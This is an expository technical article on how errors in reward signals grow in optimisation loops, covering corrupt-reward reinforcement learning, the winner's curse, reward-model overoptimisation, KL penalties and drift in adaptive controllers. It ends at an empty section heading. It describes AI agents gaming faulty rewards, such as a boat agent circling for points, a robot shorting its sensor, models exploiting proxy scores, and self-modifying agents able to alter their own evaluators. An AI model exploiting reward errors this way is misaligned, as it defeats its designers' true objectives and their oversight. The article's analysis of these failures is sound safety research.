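# Error amplification in feedback loops that optimise on unreliable reward signals

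## Optimisation loops and unreliable reward signals

An optimisation loop improves a system by repeating three steps: the system acts, an instrument or a judge measures the result, and the system adjusts itself in the direction that should improve the measurement. Control engineers use such loops to keep a controller matched to a machine whose behaviour changes. Machine-learning researchers use them to train game-playing programs and language models, and some AI agents now run them on their own instructions. The measurement is the *reward signal*, a number that the adjustments should raise (in control engineering it is usually a cost or an error, which they should lower). The *true objective* is what the designers want. The loop uses only the signal, so any error in the signal enters every adjustment. Whether the error stays small or grows from pass to pass depends on conditions that a short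 calculation can show.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of the gap between signal and objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In the model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and a "corruption function" turns the first into the second. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent earned a high observed reward by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race.

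### Static, self-tuning and self-modifying systems

Systems differ in how much of themselves the feedback loop can change. An ordinary thermostat is a *static system*, one whose parameters stay fixed whatever the value of the signal. It switches the boiler on below 20 °C and off above it, but neither the threshold nor the switching rule changes. A learning thermostat is a *self-tuning* (or *adaptive*) *system*, one that changes its own parameters in response to a measured signal. If the bedroom reached temperature ten minutes late this morning, the thermostat starts the boiler a little earlier tomorrow. A home-automation agent that rewrites the program behind the heating schedule is a *self-modifying system*, one that changes its own instructions or code. It may also change its means of evaluation, in this case the script that scores how comfortable the house was.

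The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) calls a system truly adaptive only if it uses feedback on its own performance to adjust its parameters. Autopilots on commercial jets take their controller settings from a stored table according to speed and altitude. The book calls this open-loop adaptation, because nothing measures whether the new settings improved performance.

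The other boundary depends on whether the system's structure can change. Adaptive controllers tune their coefficients and gains (the factors by which a system multiplies its inputs) while running, but keep the structure that the designer gave them, as *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) explains. Self-modifying agents can also change their structure. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) covers methods that alter an agent's prompts, memory, tools, workflow and communication channels with other agents.

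*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one such loop. On each pass, the agent decides whether to propose a new approach, refine the current solution or debug it. It then picks notes, called skills, from a library and writes a solution. A benchmark program runs the solution and returns feedback, from which the agent may write new skills for later passes. The agent cannot change the benchmark. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, the evaluator's configuration evolves from version to version, along with the policy (the rule that chooses actions), the data and the memory. However, the procedure freezes the evaluation protocol during each round.

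### Noise, bias and where they enter

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. The everyday words are *noise* and *bias*, although the JCGM reserves "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, while machine-learning papers use it for the error itself. A thermometer whose readings fluctuate randomly by half a degree is noisy. If it also reads two degrees high because it hangs above a radiator, it is biased too. Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces the random error to a tenth but does not change the two-degree error. An engineer who knows about the two-degree error can subtract it, but cannot detect it from the readings alone.

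Most reinforcement-learning methods allow for noisy rewards. Everitt and colleagues point out that corrupt rewards are harder to handle because the observed reward may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true reward.

Noise and bias are a little harder to separate in a feedback loop than in a laboratory, because the loop can turn noise into bias. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) analyses loops whose adjustments have a fixed step size α and whose noise depends on its own recent past and on the current parameter. The parameter keeps oscillating around its target with an amplitude of order √α, and its long-run average misses the target by an amount of order α. Averaging over time removes the oscillation but not the offset, while smaller steps reduce both.

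Errors can enter a reward signal through the sensor, the checker, the labels or the software that records the scores. For example, Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. A *checker* is a program, model or person that marks an output right or wrong. Programs have bugs and people can be deceived. A checker whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness supplies no usable signal (in the statistics of diagnostic tests, its Youden's index is zero).

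Many reward signals derive from human judgements, called labels, which can be both noisy and biased. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models on human choices, labellers picked the best of four texts. Two labellers agreed on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the comparisons between Reddit post summaries, against 25% expected by chance. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, and collecting more labels would reduce its effect.

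The same labellers also shared a preference for copied text, which more labels would not have diluted. They preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, although the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. They preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences even more often, 97% and 89% of the time. Each verdict was already a majority vote of three people. The researchers suspected that labellers could work quickly by checking mainly for copying.

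Reactions from ordinary users have similar faults. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat model partly on a prediction of which replies would draw a "Love" reaction. Users had often given that reaction to farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reaction signal and 2.8% with an aggressive one. The model trained with the aggressive weight sometimes repeated the word over and over.

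Even when the judge is sound, the software connecting it to the loop can fail. During the 2019 experiment, a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and a penalty that normally kept the model's text close to ordinary language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

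### The same error in three loops

The size of an error in the signal does not settle how much harm the error does. An illustrative calculation makes the point; its numbers describe no real system. Suppose that a parameter θ should be 0, and that each pass of the loop makes the adjustment

θ ← θ − 0.1 × (hθ + 0.2).

The step size is 0.1, and the 0.2 is a constant bias in the signal. How strongly the signal pulls θ back towards 0 depends on h. With h = 1 the signal is basically sound, with h = 0 it carries no information about θ, and with h = −1 it rewards movement in the wrong direction. All three loops start at the correct value.

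| System | θ after 10 steps | θ after 50 steps | θ after 100 steps | Apparent improvement after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-tuning, h = 1 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Self-tuning, h = 0 | −0.20 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.20 |
| Self-tuning, h = −1 | −0.32 | −23.3 | −2,756 | 276 |

Rearranged, the rule multiplies θ by 1 − 0.1h on each pass and then subtracts 0.02, so the outcome depends on h. For h = 1 the multiplier is 0.9, so old error decays as new error arrives, and the two balance at −0.2. For h = 0 the multiplier is 1, so old error does not decay and θ falls by 0.02 per step for as long as the loop runs. For h = −1 the multiplier is 1.1, and each pass enlarges the error left by earlier passes. The error in a self-tuning system can therefore stay bounded, drift steadily or grow exponentially, depending on how the signal relates to the true objective.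 After ten steps the three values are still close together, so a short trial may not show which case applies.

*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) gives a general theory of the bounded case, where each update follows the true slope plus a bias and noise. It assumes that the slope cannot fade away while the loss is still far from its minimum. The excess loss then falls geometrically to a floor with two parts, one from noise and one from bias. Smaller steps shrink only the noise part. For the loop with h = 1 and no noise, the paper's formula gives a floor of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, which is exactly the loss ½θ² at θ = −0.2. The floor disappears if the bias shrinks along with the slope and always stays smaller than it.

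Shrinking the steps over time does not remove the error caused by a constant bias either. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example that starts at its target of 0, with steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on and a constant error ε. Working through the update rule shows that the parameter converges to −ε. Steps that are too large can cause ever wider swings even when the signal is sound. With h = 1 and a step size of 2.1, for example, each pass multiplies θ by −1.1.

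A signal can cause steady drift even if it carries some information. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a loss function whose slope, far from the minimum, has a constant size of 1, and add a bias of 2 in the opposite direction. The bias exceeds the slope on every step, so the parameter keeps moving away from the minimum, whatever the step size. Control engineers call slow movement of this sort parameter drift. It can lead to unexpected instabilities, which Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, thought gave practitioners good reason to distrust adaptive control.

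In the exponential case, the original 0.2 hardly matters, because any disturbance is enough to start the growth. If it is replaced with pure noise of standard deviation 0.2, independent from step to step, the standard deviation of θ after 50 steps is about 0.05 for h = 1, 0.14 for h = 0 and 5.1 for h = −1. Noise therefore averages out only in loops with a restoring pull. The flipped sign in the 2019 language-model experiment is a real counterpart of h = −1, except that the training still held the text close to natural language. That limited how far the model could move, and it is also why the output was fluent and offensive instead of the expected gibberish.

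The last column of the table shows how much the measured cost, ½hθ² + 0.2θ, falls in each loop. The update rule follows the slope of this cost, which falls by 0.02 in the least damaging loop and by 276 in the most damaging one. Anyone who watched only this signal would rank the loops in reverse order. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models on one or a few processors, reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

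Even a cleverer learner cannot work out the true reward from the signal alone if any kind of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each world with a mirror image in which good states are bad and bad states are good, and in which a different corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, and a policy that does well in one does equally badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is therefore at least half that of the worst policy available. To do better, the learner needs some outside knowledge, such as a set of states where the designers can vouch for the reward.

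### What tuning gains

The static system performs best in the table only because it started at the correct value. If θ starts at 1 instead, the static system stays wrong by 1 indefinitely, while the loop with h = 1 brings θ to −0.19 after 50 steps, or to 0.005 without the bias. In the long run, the static system is more accurate than the loop only if its designers initially set θ within 0.2 of the target and the target does not move.

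The system a controller acts on, which engineers call the *plant*, often changes. Landau and colleagues compare controllers on an example plant whose natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through the run. A fixed controller designed for the original plant performs badly after the change. An adaptive version of the same controller goes through a rough transition and then recovers its intended performance, apart from a small residual oscillation that occurs because its internal model is simpler than the plant. Filtering the data removes the oscillation but slows the adaptation slightly.

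A fixed controller can also handle such changes if its designers allowed for them from the start. In the same comparison, a robust fixed design responded a little more slowly on the original plant but remained acceptable after the change, with no transition period. Landau and colleagues conclude that engineers should design the robust controller first and add adaptation where the range of possible changes is too wide for any one setting. Adding adaptation to the robust controller also gave a smaller peak during the transition than adding it to the ordinary one.

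A system tuned on a visibly biased signal can still do better than an untuned one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports an accuracy check of 30 summaries from each dataset. The untuned model got 6 of 30 right on both. The tuned model, which had learned to copy sentences from the source text, got 26 right on Reddit posts and 29 on news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, so rewarding copying made the summaries more accurate, but it also moved the model away from summarising in its own words, which the designers wanted too.

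## How search picks out the errors in a fixed reward

Many optimisation loops generate several candidates, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one. This selection favours candidates whose scoring errors happen to be positive, so the winner's score is usually too high, even when the scores are right on average.

Suppose that 100 options have true qualities that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If someone picks an option at random, the average error is 0. It is also 0 for a static system, because that system never acts on the scores. But if someone picks the option with the highest score, that score is about 3.55 on average, and half of it, about 1.77, is error.

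The calculation takes two steps. The scores have variance 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41, and the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, which gives 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. To divide that score between quality and error, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for normally distributed quality and error. When both have mean zero, it reduces to

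expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning score is error. If the error variance were a quarter of the quality variance, the winner would score about 2.80, of which 0.56 would be error.

The search is still worthwhile, since the winner's true quality averages 1.77, compared with 0 for a random option. The error is in the estimate of how much the search achieved. Researchers in several fields discovered this separately, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists their names for it: the winner's curse, post-decision surprise, the optimizer's curse and regression to the mean.

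Measuring the winner again corrects the estimate if the second measurement has a fresh error. In the example, the second score would average 1.77. Measuring again does not help if the option gets the same error each time. A *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which outputs people will prefer, normally gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors may average zero across all texts and so look like noise, but the error on any one text is a bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about using one part of the data to choose and another to evaluate. The split removes the exaggeration that comes from random noise, but not any bias in the model used for the evaluation.

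Rules that accept a change only if it appears to help have the same problem, even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with normal noise of standard deviation e. The measurement error averages zero over all trials, but about 1.53e over the 16% of trials where the change appears to help. In those trials, the harmful change appears to improve the system by about 0.53e on average.

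### More options and heavier tails

The balance between quality and error depends on how often very large errors occur. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares normal error with heavy-tailed error of the same variance (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1). True quality is normally distributed in both cases.

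| Number of options | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true quality, normal error | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's true quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |

With normal error, a wider search always finds a better option, although the gains shrink. With heavy-tailed error, true quality falls from 1.26 to 0.28 between 100 and 10,000 options, while the winning score rises from 4.2 to 17.5. True quality almost never exceeds 4 or 5, so a score of 17 has to come mostly from error, and options with huge errors have ordinary true quality on average. As the number of options grows further, the winner's true quality tends to 0, the same as picking at random. For small searches, heavy-tailed error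 is slightly less harmful because more of its values lie close to zero.

Search can also do worse than random choice if the largest errors fall on poor options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which a generator produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature on which the rare output scores highest, giving rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the generator's ordinary output, this reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability. But the output with the highest reward has an acceptability of only 0.4, while a random output from the generator averages 0.74.

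### Corrupt reward decision processes

A reinforcement learner has to visit a state to find out its reward, instead of receiving a list of scored options, so its choices determine which errors it meets. Everitt and colleagues describe this with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. The corrupt version adds a corruption function, C, so that in a state s with true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, the learner observes C(s, R(s)). For the house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, C returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and elsewhere it can return the true reward unchanged. The measure of failure is *regret*, the true reward a fully informed policy would have collected minus the true reward the learner collected.

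The mirror-image proof that no learner can succeed against every corruption works only if every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues therefore rule some of them out. They assume that the designers can guarantee that some states are uncorrupted, and that at most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. They also make the task easy by assuming that the learner can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are common. For any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

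An ordinary reinforcement learner can still do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles in the state with the highest observed reward, so it may stay permanently in a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1. A corrupt state that shows too low a reward does less damage, since it only drives the learner away from one good state among many. The learner never detects the error, because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state.

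Treating the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the goal, does not prevent this in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues construct a family of easy worlds in which both kinds of learner end up with an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The learner that treats reward as evidence assumes that some states are corrupt but has no data to identify which ones.

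Richer data can solve the problem. The learner might also observe the reward of one state from another, as when a robot asks someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that, if at most q states can be wrong, the learner can work out every true reward in finite expected time when each state is observable either from a state the designers can guarantee is reliable or from more than 2q states. A majority vote gives the right answer in the second case, and in both cases average regret falls to zero in the long run.

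The proof assumes that corruption depends on the learner's current state, not on the state being evaluated. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for a human supervisor who consistently misjudges one kind of situation, because every observer would then pass on the same mistake. Under this assumption, careful human evaluations delivered in a safe place, and stories about human values, can supply enough cross-checks. Inferring a person's goals from their actions is a borderline case, because those actions mostly give information about states close to the current one.

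### Choosing at random from the good options

When no richer data are available, the learner can reduce its exposure to reward errors by searching less hard. *Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the options that score above a threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for quantilisation in the easy environments described above.

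With threshold δ and N states, at least (1 − δ)N states qualify. At most q of them are corrupt, so a qualifying state picked at random is uncorrupted with a probability of at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)N), and an uncorrupted one has a true reward of at least δ. Multiplying the two gives a lower bound on the expected true reward, which is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/N). If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968 and at least 31 states qualify. The average regret is then at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the learners that maximise.

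The bound depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. The boat race may meet that condition, because circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilising agent could give up that 20% and choose from many winning strategies. The condition is harder to meet when the reward channel is hijacked, because the false reward may be far higher than anything the agent can earn legitimately, so the threshold would have to be low.

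Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a small grid. It had one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, it observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true reward was 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed about the same reward, and its true reward was 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilising agent's true reward was only 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs. Most tiles had low rewards, so the grid did not satisfy the assumption behind the bound, which may be why the theoretically best threshold of 0.8 was unreliable.

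The type of randomness also matters. Common exploration methods choose actions at random, so they reach the corrupt state more often when most actions lead there. Quantilisation chooses at random among states, so the number of routes to a state does not affect how likely it is to be chosen.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, raises two objections to quantilising. First, raising the threshold seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly, so anyone who tunes the threshold by results has a reason to set it too high. Second, a quantilising agent that modifies itself has no particular reason to keep quantilising.

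### Reward-model overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of search on language models. They studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a reward model on human comparisons of texts and then train a language model to earn higher scores from it. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check every result against the gold model.

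They optimised with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy using the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log-ratio between the new policy's probability for an output and the starting policy's. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

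The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

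Larger proxies gave higher peaks and later declines. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak occurred. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

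Independent normal error cannot explain the decline, because under the formula for dividing a score, true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to that kind of error. They attribute the β term mostly to the relation between proxy and gold scores weakening as optimisation moves the policy away from the texts on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiment could not measure errors in human judgements, because the gold model's scores served as the truth.

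Later work found similar curves in direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model on the preference data itself, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to a human-written one. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

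The finding about model size has held up less well. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the weak dependence on policy size was measured at only two sizes. It also reports that under direct alignment a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, and cites experiments in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, so the effect of size varies across settings.

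Another common practice is to collect fresh human labels during training and fit a new reward model to them, so the reward changes with the learner. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to ten would then add as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but that each further round helps less.

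The largest revision concerns the amount of data, for which the 2022 experiments found no clean formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. The √K part arises for the same reason that the normal-error columns of the table grow slowly. The best of n standard normal draws is about √(2 log n), and selecting it uses about log n nats of KL divergence. The log M part arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the data cannot support a search over more answers than that.

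To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √log M, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. The broad pattern also held when noise flipped a third of the labels.

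Collecting more data allows harder optimisation, but the limit rises slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Over the whole experiment, a 500-fold increase in data raised √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning and with human labels.

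### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

If errors grow with distance from the starting policy, an obvious remedy is to penalise that distance. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook since updated, a KL penalty was still the most popular way to restrain the policy in 2026. The training reward becomes the reward model's score minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

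Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did little more than stop the optimisation earlier. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine when a KL penalty can work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus error, and find that whether the penalty can work depends on the tails of the error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true utility than that policy.

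Suppose a policy's probability of producing outputs with rewards above some high level t is raised to c/t. These rare outputs alone add at least c to the average reward, since each has a reward above t. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rises. In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For the heavy-tailed error in the table and c = 10, the divergence is about 1.2 nats at t = 100, 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. By contrast, raising the average of a standard normal variable by 10 requires 50 nats.

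Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the true utility of the best policy instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if utility and error are both standard normal, the best policy under a penalty λ raises the mean of each by 1/λ, with a KL divergence of 1/λ² nats. Half of the gain in reward is error, as in the selection example, and the other half is true utility.

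Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out larger errors elsewhere.

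Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, although the favourable theorem seems to rule it out if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, because the features that produce large errors may also make a text worse. Without independence, the theorem's conclusion can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of utility. Suppose that utility is standard normal, and that the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in that middle band, so their average utility can never rise much above 1, however strict the selection.

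One response is to replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the starting policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family that includes one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared probability ratios. Because the ratios are squared, turning an extremely rare output into a merely rare one adds a great deal to the divergence. For a reward with variance 1 under the starting policy, a standard inequality shows that raising the average by 10 needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 100, however heavy the tail. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the divergence rules out unbounded reward inflation for a class of tails that includes many heavy ones. This bounds the increase in the proxy reward but does not ensure that the increase reflects a real improvement.

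*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes that objection to distance limits in general. Restricting a policy to a smaller region still leaves it maximising a faulty reward, so the paper calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" and proposes correcting the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers some experimental support. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on a reward model designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers performed better without the penalty.

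Some recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the KL penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports. One used rules instead of a learned reward model to mark answers right or wrong, so any errors in its reward came from those rules.

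## Parameter drift and instability in self-tuning controllers

A self-tuning controller takes its error signal from the machine it drives, so each adjustment changes the data used for the next one, whereas a reward model stays fixed while a search runs against it. Control engineers can prove that such self-tuning loops converge when the model of the machine is correct and the sensors are exact. Small errors in either can make the tuned parameters drift, which can make the loop unstable.

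### A controller with one adjustable parameter

In *model-reference adaptive control*, the designer specifies how the plant should behave, in the form of a *reference model*, and the controller adjusts its parameters until the plant behaves like the model. Suppose that the plant is

ẋ = ax + u,

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the control and a is an unknown constant. The reference model is ẋₘ = −2xₘ + r, where r is the command. With the control u = kx + r, the plant matches the model exactly if k = −(a + 2). For an unstable plant with a = 1, the right value is −3. The designer does not know a, so the controller starts from a guess and corrects it using the *tracking error* e = x − xₘ:

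rate of change of k = −γ × e × x.

The adaptation gain γ sets how fast the rule changes k. If the state is positive and above the model's state, the rule lowers k, which pushes the state down harder.

Let k* be the right value of k. Then the error obeys ė = −2e + (k − k*)x. The function V = e² + (k − k*)²/γ combines the tracking error and the parameter error, and its rate of change is −4e² + 2(k − k*)xe − 2(k − k*)xe. The last two terms cancel and leave −4e², so V can never increase, and for any bounded command e tends to zero. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the general version of this proof. The proof does not show that k reaches k*, because the updates stop when e is zero, whatever the value of k.

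Suppose next that the sensor reads 0.1 too high and the command is zero. A fixed controller with k = −3 settles at x = −0.15, which is wrong by an amount proportional to the sensor error. The adaptive controller receives a reading of −0.05 when the model's output is 0, so the error and the measured state are both −0.05. Their product is positive, so the rule lowers k. A lower k brings the reading closer to zero but never to zero, so k keeps falling without limit. With γ = 1, it reaches about −7.8 after 10,000 seconds and −32 after 1,000,000. Noise that averages zero has a similar effect, because the product is the square of the reading and lowers k whether the reading is positive or negative.

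*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* compares this drift to the wind-up of an integrator, a component that adds up its input over time, so a small constant error becomes a large total. The drift is hard to notice because performance improves while it lasts. In the example, the true state moves from −0.15 towards −0.1. A large feedback gain k is dangerous because real plants have delays and vibrations that the model leaves out, and strong feedback can excite them.

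k can drift even if the disturbance fades. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, constructs a disturbance for a plant of the same form that makes k drift to minus infinity while the state stays bounded. In the simulated case, the formulas imply that the state, the control and the disturbance all decay to zero. After 5,000 seconds, the state is about 0.03 and k is about −188.

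### The MIT rule

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed an earlier update rule, the *MIT rule*, in the late 1950s without proving that it was stable. It uses gradient descent on the square of the tracking error e, so each parameter changes in proportion to −e times the sensitivity of e to that parameter. Anderson reviews the rule's unpredictable failures.

A standard textbook calculation explains the unpredictability. Suppose that the designer knows a plant's dynamics but not its gain, and puts an adjustable gain θ in front of it. The plant behaves like a damped spring, ÿ + ẏ + y = θr, and the right value of θ is 1. The sensitivity of the error to θ is then the output of the reference model, yₘ, so the rule changes θ at the rate −γeyₘ. For a constant command r, the model's output settles at r. Small deviations of θ from 1 grow or decay at rates given by the roots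 of

s³ + s² + s + γr² = 0,

and they all decay only if γr² is less than 1.

With γ = 0.1, the loop is stable at a command of 3, where γr² is 0.9, and unstable at a command of 4, where it is 1.6. A controller could therefore pass every test at small commands and then fail at a larger one. If θ were fixed, the size of the command would not affect stability. On a first-order plant, ẏ + y = θr, the same rule is stable for constant commands of any size, so a lag that the designer thought negligible can determine whether the loop is stable.

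Replacing the sensitivity with the measured state, as in the one-parameter example, makes the troublesome terms cancel for every γ and every command. But proofs of this kind need their own assumptions. For one class of adaptive controller, Landau and colleagues list an exactly known delay, known upper limits on the plant's complexity and a known sign for its leading gain. They call this the ideal case and cite published examples in which unmodelled dynamics or certain disturbances caused instability.

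### Bursting

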